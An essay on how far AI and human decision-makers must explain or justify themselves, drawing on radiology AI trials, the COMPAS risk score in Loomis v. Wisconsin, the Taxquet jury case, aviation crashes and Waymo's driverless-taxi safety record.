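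If the AI is opaque, the doctor has two bad choices. She can keep to her own plan, although she knows the AI is right more often than she is, or she can give up her plan without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think she loses some integrity if she gives it up. That seems a minor loss compared with a patient's health, and most patients would want her to accept it. But they also argue that a doctor who understands why she was wrong can do better with the next patient, even without the AI, while one who merely obeys learns nothing and may gradually lose her skill.

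Lim and colleagues treat transparency as one reason to prefer a system, which greater accuracy may outweigh, so they do not claim that opaque AI is unacceptable. They also define transparency strictly. A separate program that explains the AI counts only if its explanations are highly faithful, and they leave open whether anyone can build such a program for the best systems.

Savulescu also co-wrote *All you need is…. justification*, which holds that a good justification can do more than a faithful explanation. Here he and his co-authors are more cautious. They compare an AI that produces justifications for another AI's decisions to a doctor who hires a brilliant speechwriter to defend everything she does. The speeches would convince people whether she was right or wrong, so they would give her patients no reason to trust her.

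### Whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes

The experiments are less encouraging than the theory. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients admitted with severe breathing problems, and asked them to identify the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also shaded the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it.

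The researchers also used models that they had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when they also saw the shading. The explanations therefore undid only about a fifth of the loss, and even that could be chance. Doctors like these would catch far fewer than the 52 mistakes out of 120 that the invented hospital needed.

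Lim and colleagues conclude from this study that designers should consult clinicians and that clinicians need better training in AI. Buijsman responds similarly to other disappointing experiments. He points out that participants who received explanations often could not predict the system's answers any better than those who had not, so the explanations had failed to explain. This diagnosis is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to refute, because any explanation that doesn't help can count as not a real one. A hospital choosing among the tools on sale needs to know whether those tools help.

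Explanations sometimes do help radiologists judge when to trust an AI. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the areas that had influenced its conclusion than when it gave only the conclusion. They followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, as Buijsman hopes. The results may differ from the other study's because the tasks differ. A radiologist can check whether a highlighted spot contains a lesion, but she can't tell from highlighting alone whether cloudiness in a lung comes from pneumonia or heart failure.

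In the wider literature, philosophers cite a 2023 experiment by Vered and others on opposite sides. Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations can reduce people's overreliance on automated systems, depending on the type of explanation and the subject. Hatherley and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations failed to reduce overreliance and in some cases increased it. They also describe a 2018 study in which explanation tools produced reassuring pictures even for untrained models, which had learned nothing to explain.

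Hatherley and colleagues still defend post hoc explanations, partly by arguing that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. This version of the double standard argument is a fair reply to anyone who would reject post hoc explanations merely because they are imperfect. It is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to buy an explanation tool. If the tool doesn't improve decisions, poor explanations from human experts are no reason to pay for it.

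Their more practical suggestion is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Software could make a doctor wait 30 seconds, for example, or record her own opinion first. MASAI had a mild version of this, since radiologists were supposed to finish reading a scan before they switched on the AI's marks. But they could already see the risk score, and no published comparison shows how much the rule contributed to the results.

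### What a patient needs and what a doctor needs

A shaded X-ray would be little use to most patients. A woman who gets the all-clear mainly wants to know how likely it is that the screening missed something. The trial provides a good answer, since about 1.5 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed before their next screening. She might also ask why only one radiologist looked at her scan when two looked at her mother's. The programme can justify this policy by citing the trial, without knowing how Transpara arrived at her score.

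When the programme recalls a woman, she needs to know whether she has cancer, which the biopsy will show. If she does, she has to choose a treatment. Her doctor should be able to tell her what each option offers and why he recommends one, in terms of what matters to her. Accuracy alone can't settle the choice, because two women with the same tumour may reasonably disagree about how much discomfort they would accept for a slightly better chance of survival. If an AI recommended chemotherapy without giving reasons, she would have nothing to weigh against her own wishes.

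The radiologist has a different problem. She may read a hundred scans in a session, most of them from healthy women, and the AI may have got one of them wrong. She can't identify that scan from the trial's overall results. An explanation would be useful if it let her identify it, but until there is better evidence that explanations do this, her best protection is probably to look carefully at each scan before she looks at the AI's marks.

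## A judge who gives reasons, a jury that gives none and a secret risk score

No test can show that six years was the right prison sentence, the way a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to recall a woman. Courts therefore can't judge their decisions by results as screening programmes do, and they depend more on reasons. Most legal systems expect a judge to give reasons, but many don't expect them from a jury. Some American judges also consult risk-scoring software whose maker won't disclose how it works.

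### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The state dropped the others, but the judge could still take them into account in sentencing.

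The judge ordered a background report, which came with an assessment by COMPAS, a program Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks, shown as bars on a scale from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes the judge telling Loomis at sentencing that he was ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half years.

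Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, for three reasons. He couldn't check whether his scores were accurate, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. The scores were based on data about groups, although a defendant has a right to an individualized sentence. COMPAS also took his sex into account. An expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

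The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices rejected Loomis's appeal. They answered his complaint about secrecy by saying that he had seen everything the judge saw. He could dispute the scores and check the 21 answers about his past listed in the report, such as that police had arrested him 12 times. The court contrasted this with a Florida case in which the judge imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw.

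This reply covers the program's inputs but not how the program used them. Loomis could have proved that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, but he couldn't have found out whether that changed his score. He also couldn't argue that the program gave too much weight to arrests from his youth, since he didn't know how much weight it gave them.

### What the court allowed

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score may help them decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains COMPAS scores has to warn the judge in writing that:

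- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares offenders with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
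- COMPAS was developed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings are candid, but it is hard to see how a judge should use them. A judge who reads that the scores may be too high for minority offenders still doesn't know how much to discount a particular score. The restrictions are also difficult to apply. A judge who decides that a man can't live safely in the community has usually decided to send him to prison, so a score that is allowed to influence the first decision will also influence the second.

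Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote a separate opinion to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An outsider could hardly tell which a judge had done. The court accepted the sentencing judge's word that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people's reports about what influenced them are often unreliable, and he had cited the scores at sentencing.

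The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

### Secrecy and complexity

People call both COMPAS and a neural network black boxes, but for different reasons. Northpointe could have published how COMPAS weighs each factor, and Loomis's lawyer could then have hired somebody to explain it. Even if the developers of a large neural network published all its parameters, the lawyer would still not know why it had classified his client as dangerous.

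For this reason, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient. They want a description of its method that judges and defendants can follow, and enough access for outsiders to test whether it performs as its developers claim. They think trade secrets are acceptable in software that recommends films but not in software that affects someone's liberty.

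The double standard argument does not justify Northpointe's secrecy. It compares the complexity of a machine with that of a brain, but Northpointe kept its formula secret as a business decision. No judge could refuse to explain a sentence by claiming that her way of weighing evidence was valuable property. When Loomis asked how COMPAS weighed his arrests, he was asking for the kind of information that judges routinely give.

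The secrecy left the court itself poorly informed. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused, which Abrahamson thought was a mistake.

The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that being a man raised his score. The state believed that the program calculated everyone's risk the same way, then ranked men against men and women against women. Rerunning the program with the same answers but the sex changed to female would probably have settled the matter. A lower score would have supported Loomis. If the state was right, the score would have been higher, because fewer women have a record like his and she would have ranked nearer the top of her group. The court approved the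 use of sex on the ground that it made the scores more accurate, but did not find out which account was true.

The secrecy may not have protected anything of value to the courts. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A court could print such a model on half a page and let defendants calculate their own scores.

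Outsiders can still test a secret program by comparing its scores with what happened later. Journalists at ProPublica did this with data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that COMPAS more often wrongly rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Moore and colleagues report that California now requires an audit every three years of the risk assessment programs its courts use before trial, and they want other states to do the same for sentencing and parole. They point out that courts used some DNA software in thousands of cases before anyone discovered important flaws in it. Even if an audit shows that a program is wrong too often about some group of people, a defendant can't learn from it whether the program was wrong about him.

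### What a judge's reasons are for

A judge's stated reasons can be useful even if they reveal little about his psychology. For example, they show which rule he applied. The judge in Loomis's case at first misunderstood how he could treat the charges that the state had dropped. Because he stated the rule aloud, everyone could hear the mistake. He took a break to read the leading case on the subject and then continued correctly.

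Reasons also make it possible to appeal. Wisconsin's higher courts can overturn a sentence if the judge didn't explain his reasoning, misapplied the law or relied on an improper factor. Loomis had something to challenge because the judge had mentioned COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer admitted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never referred to it. This dependence on what the judge says is also a weakness, because a judge who looked at the same three bars without mentioning them would have given Loomis nothing to challenge.

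A higher court's reasons bind judges in later cases, so the next defendant in Wisconsin with a high COMPAS score can insist that the judge see the warnings and name other grounds for the sentence. A trial judge's reasons don't bind other judges, but a lawyer can quote them back to him when he treats a similar offender differently. A risk score creates no such commitment. If COMPAS gives Loomis a 9 for violence, nobody can infer from it what should happen to the next defendant.

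### What a judge's reasons can leave out

Zerilli and colleagues think that people overestimate these benefits. Judges have wide discretion, which appeal courts review only within narrow limits. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, because only the trial judge saw the witness. Losing parties often need permission to appeal. A judge may also decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent that supports it. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review which concluded that hostile publicity affects judges and jurors about equally.

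Loomis's case supports them on discretion. The most serious accusation against him was that he took part in the shooting, but no court had convicted him of that. The judge said Loomis's explanation didn't fit the facts, gave more weight to the state's version, and treated the shooting as a serious reason for a longer sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this in a few paragraphs. Reports in Wisconsin must now warn judges about five limitations of COMPAS, but they carry no warning about the limitations of a judge's own impression of a defendant.

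The best-known evidence that judges' opinions may conceal what influenced their decisions comes from Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges who led parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Presumably no judge gave the time since the last break as a reason for refusing a request. Many later works cite the study, including *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026).

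The order of the cases wasn't random, however, so the pattern doesn't show that the judges were hungry or tired. In a reply published the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners who had a lawyer. The success rate would therefore tend to fall during a session even if the judges never tired. The original researchers answered that the pattern remained after they allowed for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

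Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation in 2016. Granting parole took longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. His simulations suggested that this could account for a good part of the decline. A fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing is also suspiciously large for an effect of hunger, because lawyers working there would have noticed it.

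The study is therefore poor evidence that meals decide who goes free, but it does show that finding such an influence requires comparing many cases, as with COMPAS in Broward County. No one could have found the pattern by reading the judges' opinions.

### A jury's verdict

Juries are better evidence than judges that the law tolerates unexplained decisions by people. A jury can send someone to prison for decades by answering "yes", without giving reasons.

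In 2003 Richard Taxquet and seven other people stood trial for the 1991 murder of a Belgian politician in Liège, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). An anonymous informer, passing on what someone else had told him, had named Taxquet as one of the people who planned the killing. The trial court said that this information proved nothing by itself, and refused a request to have the informer examined.

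Four of the 32 questions put to the jury were about Taxquet. The jurors had to decide whether he was guilty of the murder, whether he was guilty of trying to murder the politician's partner, and whether each crime was premeditated. They answered "yes" to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years.

Taxquet couldn't tell from these answers what the jury thought he had done. A single question covered personally carrying out the killing, giving essential help, and inciting someone else to do it by gifts, threats or even printed matter. He also couldn't tell whether the jurors had believed the informer, regardless of what the trial court had told them about him.

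The case went to the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of 17 judges. Countries may choose their own systems of criminal justice, and the court accepted that a jury can convict without giving reasons if the procedure as a whole protects the accused against arbitrary decisions and allows him to understand his conviction. The British government had argued that its juries need not explain their verdicts because the judge first sums up the case in detail. Safeguards that can take the place of reasons include the judge's directions to the jury on the law and the evidence, and precise questions to the jury that give the verdict a structure. The court also considers whether the accused can appeal.

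Belgium lost because its safeguards were too weak in this case. The indictment and the questions put to the jury both contained too little information about Taxquet's part in the crimes. The questions were imprecise and not specific to him, although there were eight defendants. He could appeal only on points of law. Belgium had to pay him €4,000, the Law Gazette reported.

A later case, *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), shows that the test can be satisfied quite easily. A mother had killed her five children, and the experts at her trial eventually agreed unanimously that she was not criminally responsible, but the jury decided that she was. The European Court of Human Rights found the safeguards adequate. According to one dissenting opinion, available on the legal research site Lexploria, even the majority doubted whether the questions alone could have told her why the jury found her guilty.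 A defendant has an unusually strong claim to know why lay people overruled every expert in the case, and it is hard to believe that the directions and questions fully met it.

Belgium has since changed its law to require the court to state the main reasons for a conviction. Professional judges help to write them. In a separate opinion in Taxquet's case (available on Lexploria), Judge Sverre Erik Jebens doubted that such reasons would reflect what the jurors really thought. Critics raise the same doubt about software that explains a neural network from the outside. A judge who summarises the thinking of twelve jurors may also make it seem more orderly than it was.

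### Whether an algorithm could have a jury's safeguards

Precise questions would be the easiest safeguard to provide. A bar labelled "violent recidivism" is about as vague as the question about Taxquet. A program could instead estimate separately how likely a man is to miss his court date, commit a minor offence or injure someone within two years. Moore and colleagues recommend such numbers because people overestimate the danger when they read only "high risk". They also want a program to flag any answer that is uncertain because its data include few people with a similar record.

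A judge's directions to jurors are harder to reproduce in a program. A judge can tell jurors to ignore a newspaper story, but nobody can check whether a particular jury did. Developers can leave race out of a program's data, but its scores may still reflect race through neighbourhood or family background. An auditor can, however, check how the scores differ between groups.

An appeal would have to work differently too. A court can order a new trial with a new jury, which may reach a different verdict. The same program given the same facts will usually produce the same score, so an appeal against the score has to go to a person who is free to disagree with it. Wisconsin's corrections department already expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the program doesn't capture.

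A program that met all these conditions might pass the test that Belgium failed, especially if it only advised a judge who then gave her own reasons. A program that returned only a score would probably fail, since a defendant who sees a high score understands the decision no better than Taxquet understood his conviction.

But these safeguards are only part of why juries are allowed to give no reasons. When Belgium became independent, the framers of its constitution regarded the jury as a symbol of the people's sovereignty. Twelve citizens decide a single case with no credentials or track record, and nobody knows how often juries are right. People who accept unexplained verdicts do so partly because they want ordinary citizens to stand between the state and the accused. A company's program can't fill that role, however accurate it is, so the jury's exemption is weak support for exempting software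 too.

### Asking for a justification instead

Babic and colleagues think the whole debate has focused on the wrong kind of reason. A motivating reason is one that moves somebody to act. A normative reason is one that counts in favour of the action, whether or not it moved anybody. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood, so he donates blood to get it tested. His wish for a test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

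They argue that people affected by AI need normative reasons, and that explanation software can't be trusted to provide either kind of reason. The software is meant to show what led to the system's decision, but its simplified account fits only cases close to the one it explains, so the factors it cites for one person may be wrong for the next. They add that understanding a system doesn't guarantee that it deserves trust. Suppose a simple program allocates donor organs fairly, except that anyone who drives a red sports car has a slightly lower chance of getting one. People can see exactly how the program works, including this penalty, so they shouldn't trust it.

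Their main comparison is with appeals. An appeal judge may suspect that a trial judge favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she normally sets this suspicion aside and asks whether his reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues want people to approach AI in the same way. If a program puts a patient called Tom 57th in a queue for kidneys, the hospital should be able to defend his place by citing, for example, his need, his chance of surviving surgery and a commitment to ignore race. They imagine a queue in which the first 50 places go to older white patients in poor health and the other 50 go to young black patients in good health. Tom's place in that queue would be hard to justify, unless perhaps a fair lottery had produced it.

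They don't think every decision requires this. Nobody needs a justification for each stock trade a program makes, but someone who is refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification the way they apply for an appeal.

Muralidharan and Savulescu's *All you need is…. justification* also prefers justification to transparency, and its example is closer to Loomis. A parole board can't satisfy a prisoner by proving that the psychiatrist who called her dangerous is nearly always right. She wants to know what makes it true that she is still dangerous. This seems correct, and it explains what was missing from the three bars. Loomis could dispute an answer like "You have repeatedly broken the conditions of your release", but not "you scored high".

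The two papers differ on who should write the justification, although Savulescu is an author of both. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a second program, trained on subjects that include moral philosophy, which would argue for the first program's decisions. They accept that it would sometimes defend a wrong decision, but hope that people would notice the flaws in its argument. Babic and colleagues think that people should generally write the justification themselves, because no collection of facts can determine which ethical principle should come first. Their view is safer for a courtroom, because a judge who could order a fluent defence of any sentence would have less reason to think about whether the sentence was right.

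Justification may also depend on transparency more than Muralidharan and Savulescu allow. They discuss a program that used predicted spending as a substitute for medical need when allocating health care. They argue that knowing this doesn't tell anyone whether the allocation was correct. That is true, but critics could question the substitute only because they knew about it. Risk scores have a similar weakness. They count arrests, and a man who lives where there are more police may be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A defendant needs to know how much his arrests counted before he can argue that they counted too much.

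### A defensible sentence with a forbidden reason behind it

Loomis's sentence was probably justifiable. He had 12 arrests and a long history of failing under supervision, the judge considered the crime serious, and six years in prison was far below the maximum. His lawyer didn't claim that these grounds were too weak to support the sentence.

But a justifiable sentence can still be unlawful. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of improper factors such as race or gender. If Loomis had proved that the judge gave him six years partly because he was a man, he could have had a new hearing, even if another judge might have given a woman with the same record the same sentence. The rule concerns what influenced the judge, which Babic and colleagues want to set aside.

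They make one exception, acknowledging that an appeal judge would care whether the trial judge had taken a bribe. They call this extreme, but prejudice raises the same problem and is much more common. It is especially hard to detect when the law allows a wide range of sentences. A judge might give a white man four years and a black man six for the same crime, though their records are identical. Both sentences are within the permitted range, and the judge can write a respectable defence of either. Someone who reads only the black man's file will find nothing wrong with it, because his race affected only which of several defensible sentences he got.

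Babic and colleagues could reply that a court has to justify the overall pattern of its sentences as well as each one. Their kidney queue example depends on comparing decisions, and a similar comparison would expose a judge who consistently gave black defendants longer sentences. This is a good reply when there are thousands of similar decisions to compare. But one judge may never sentence enough similar offenders for a pattern to emerge, and even a clear pattern wouldn't show whether race made a difference in a particular case.

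In practice, courts often settle for justification too. A defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge actually relied on an improper factor, which is very hard once the judge has put good reasons on the record. In an earlier Wisconsin case, a judge had criticised a defendant named Harris for being unemployed while his child's mother worked. Harris said that the judge was punishing him for being a stay-at-home father. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him because it found that he wasn't his daughter's main carer and that the judge had legitimate grounds to call him irresponsible.

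With a human judge, there may be no better option than asking for a justification. But anyone with access to COMPAS could have rerun Loomis's case with his sex changed to female. Babic and colleagues prefer simple, readable models for critical decisions wherever such models work well enough, and a simple model may well be able to do the job of COMPAS. If nobody can read the software, a court that asked only for a justification would give up the chance to look for forbidden reasons by rerunning cases.

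## Pilots, driverless taxis and the predictability of errors

Judging humans and machines by their results should be easier in transport than in criminal sentencing, since a crash is obvious and nobody can measure whether a prison sentence was right. But airlines still can't choose pilots by their crash records, because fatal accidents are so rare that nearly all pilots, including the bad ones, retire without having one. Passengers rely on other evidence, which a driverless taxi may not be able to provide.

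### What trust in a pilot rests on

In the United States, an airline pilot needs the highest grade of licence, which usually takes 1,500 hours of flying, and a captain needs a further qualification for each type of aircraft. Captains return to a simulator about every six months to practise handling engine fires and failed instruments, which they may never face in flight. A doctor examines them once a year, or twice a year from the age of 40. Every airliner has two pilots, so each can notice the other's mistakes. Recorders store their voices and the movements of the controls in case nobody survives a crash to describe it.

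None of this requires a pilot to explain how she judges when to raise the nose before touchdown. The tests are also short. A simulator check lasts a few hours and covers a handful of emergencies, and a driving test in many American states takes less than half an hour. It would be reckless to license an unfamiliar machine on so little evidence.

It is reasonable with people because examiners know from other people which skills go together. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will stop for one in a red coat, and one who can read a road sign at noon can read it at dusk. The examiner doesn't check each of these, since she has never met a driver who could do one and not the other. She also knows how people fail. Tired pilots miss radio calls, and confused ones may stare at a single instrument and stop talking. A colleague in the next seat can recognise the signs because he has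 been tired and confused himself.

The survey experiments suggested that people also project their own way of thinking onto experts they know little about, and so overestimate how well they understand those experts. An examiner's expectations have a better basis, because she has tested many candidates and seen where she was wrong. Her expectations can still be wrong, and aviation has a second safeguard for when they are.

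### A mistake the pilot could not have explained

On 23 February 2019, a Boeing 767 cargo plane dived into a bay while descending towards Houston, killing all three people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded that one of the pilots had accidentally switched on a mode meant for abandoning a landing. The engines increased thrust and the aircraft accelerated. In cloud, the inner ear can't distinguish acceleration from tilting backwards, so the first officer probably felt the nose rising steeply and pushed it down. He had also failed several checks during his career and concealed some of those failures from the airline.

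If he had survived, he might have said that he pushed the nose down because it was too high. That would have been a sincere and accurate account of what he believed, but it would not have helped prevent the next accident. Investigators wanted to know what had produced the belief. They found part of the answer in the way airlines shared pilots' training records and part in the inner ear, whose role he could hardly have discovered by introspection.

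Aviation investigators therefore do seek causal explanations of human error. Zerilli and colleagues say that nobody has ever required people to explain their decisions at the level of design. Strictly speaking this is true, because the investigators have to find the explanation, not the pilot. But these investigations show that society is not always content with the reasons people give, since it accepts them or asks for none after an ordinary landing but looks much deeper after a crash.

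### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

Günther and Kasirzadeh use a similar dive to argue that the kind of explanation that suits people is sometimes wrong for machines. According to the official investigations, two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

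The aircraft had software that automatically lowered the nose if it was so high that the wings might lose their lift. The software relied on one sensor to measure this, a small vane on the side of the aircraft that turns with the airflow. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up each time until the crew lost control.

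Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance would say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this explains too little, because many different designs could have led to the same "belief". For instance, the software might have misread a correct signal, or two sensors might have failed at once. A design explanation identifies the software's reliance on one sensor, which shows what to change. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree.

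Günther and Kasirzadeh call this the argument from determination, since an algorithm's design determines what it does. They infer that people, who choose that design, are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, and should therefore hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency unless the burden is too great.

The Houston crash complicates this. The first officer also "believed" that the nose was too high, and the useful explanation again concerned a sensor, his inner ear. Günther and Kasirzadeh anticipate the general point with the example of a neurological disorder that makes people swear involuntarily. We explain the swearing by the disorder and don't look for the person's reasons. They reply that algorithms are usually easier to examine than brains. This is true, but it makes the standard less of a double one, because in both crashes the investigators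 looked for the deepest explanation they could find and found more in the software.

The intentional explanation was also useful. Engineers needed to know about the sensor, but the Lion Air crew mainly needed to know what the software was trying to do. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the crew didn't know it existed. A sentence such as "the aircraft will push its nose down if it thinks you are about to stall" might have told them why the nose was dropping. Pilots on the previous day's flight met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that was lowering the nose.

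The software used no machine learning. Programmers had written its rules, and anyone with access to the code could have understood them, unlike the proper black boxes in Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument. The crashes show how valuable a design explanation can be when one exists, but not that engineers could find one for a neural network that misjudged what its cameras recorded.

### Waymo's crash record

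Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, using software that includes machine learning. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and divides crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries were also significantly less common.

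*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study that has not yet passed peer review, reached similar conclusions in July. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, while people fail to report over half of their crashes to the police. To make the figures more comparable, the researchers read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

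In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that passed this test. These are the differences from human drivers in the same areas, per mile driven:

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% fewer |
| Crashes involving no other vehicle | 85% fewer |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% fewer |
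| Being hit from behind | 40% fewer |

The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the overall reduction at 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

This evidence is weaker because the companies wrote the accounts. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to accounts from all the companies, and found that they often leave out relevant facts. In 512 cases the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, but the model classified 240 of these incidents as too minor to report, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police. The IIHS researchers may have missed some crashes in the same way. But Waymo's cars would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the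 researchers would have had to miss two out of every three, which is hard to believe.

The study leaves little doubt that these cars had fewer ordinary crashes than people did on the same city streets. It doesn't cover freeways, which the researchers excluded because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. It also can't show much about deaths, because 50 million miles is too short a distance for that.

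### How many miles it takes to show that a driver is safe

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars are less deadly than that. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving a given distance without one is

e^(−rate × miles)

where e is about 2.718. At the human rate, the chance of no deaths in 50 million miles is 58 per cent. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have had better than even odds of finishing the period that the IIHS studied without killing anyone.

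To be 95 per cent confident, the company has to drive so far that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The rate multiplied by the miles must then equal 3.00, which is the natural logarithm of 20. Dividing 3.00 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this calculation in 2016. Any deaths along the way increase the distance:

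| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Even this shows only that the fleet is less deadly than average. The mileage required also changes with the American death rate, which has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, as *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, about 224 million miles without a death would be enough. These rates include country roads and freeways, so they are a poor match for taxis that drive mainly in cities.

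Waymo has probably covered the distance by now. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the company's own figures of 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. If Waymo kept up that pace of roughly 15 million miles a month, it passed 275 million in the summer of 2026. But some crashes involving its cars have been fatal. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. Whether to count that death against Waymo is a matter of judgement, and the table shows that one such decision changes the required distance by 160 million miles.

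No human could pass this test. A person who drives 13,500 miles a year, about the American average, would need some 20,000 years to cover 275 million miles. New drivers get a licence after a half-hour test because the examiner can assume that they resemble the millions who came before them. No one can assume this of Waymo's cars, so the company has to show over many miles that they are safe. It makes sense to treat people and the cars differently in this way, even if neither can explain how they drive.

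### What a software update does to the record

Waymo changes its cars' software before they have driven 275 million miles. At 15 million miles a month, covering that distance takes about a year and a half, but the version released in August 2025 lasted about three months. That version also had a fault that earlier versions didn't.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. That autumn, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for these buses but then drive on too early. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

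Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no trouble with school buses until the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. Engineers had not touched the features themselves, but the features began to produce dangerous behaviour. The software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

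This explanation combines the intentional stance with the design stance. Waymo's statement that the system "reasoned that it should proceed" explains what a particular car did, and the change in the prediction method explains why the cars started doing it in September. Engineers seem to have used both, since their repair stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the children. Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that the design matters, but here a description in terms of goals also pointed to the repair.

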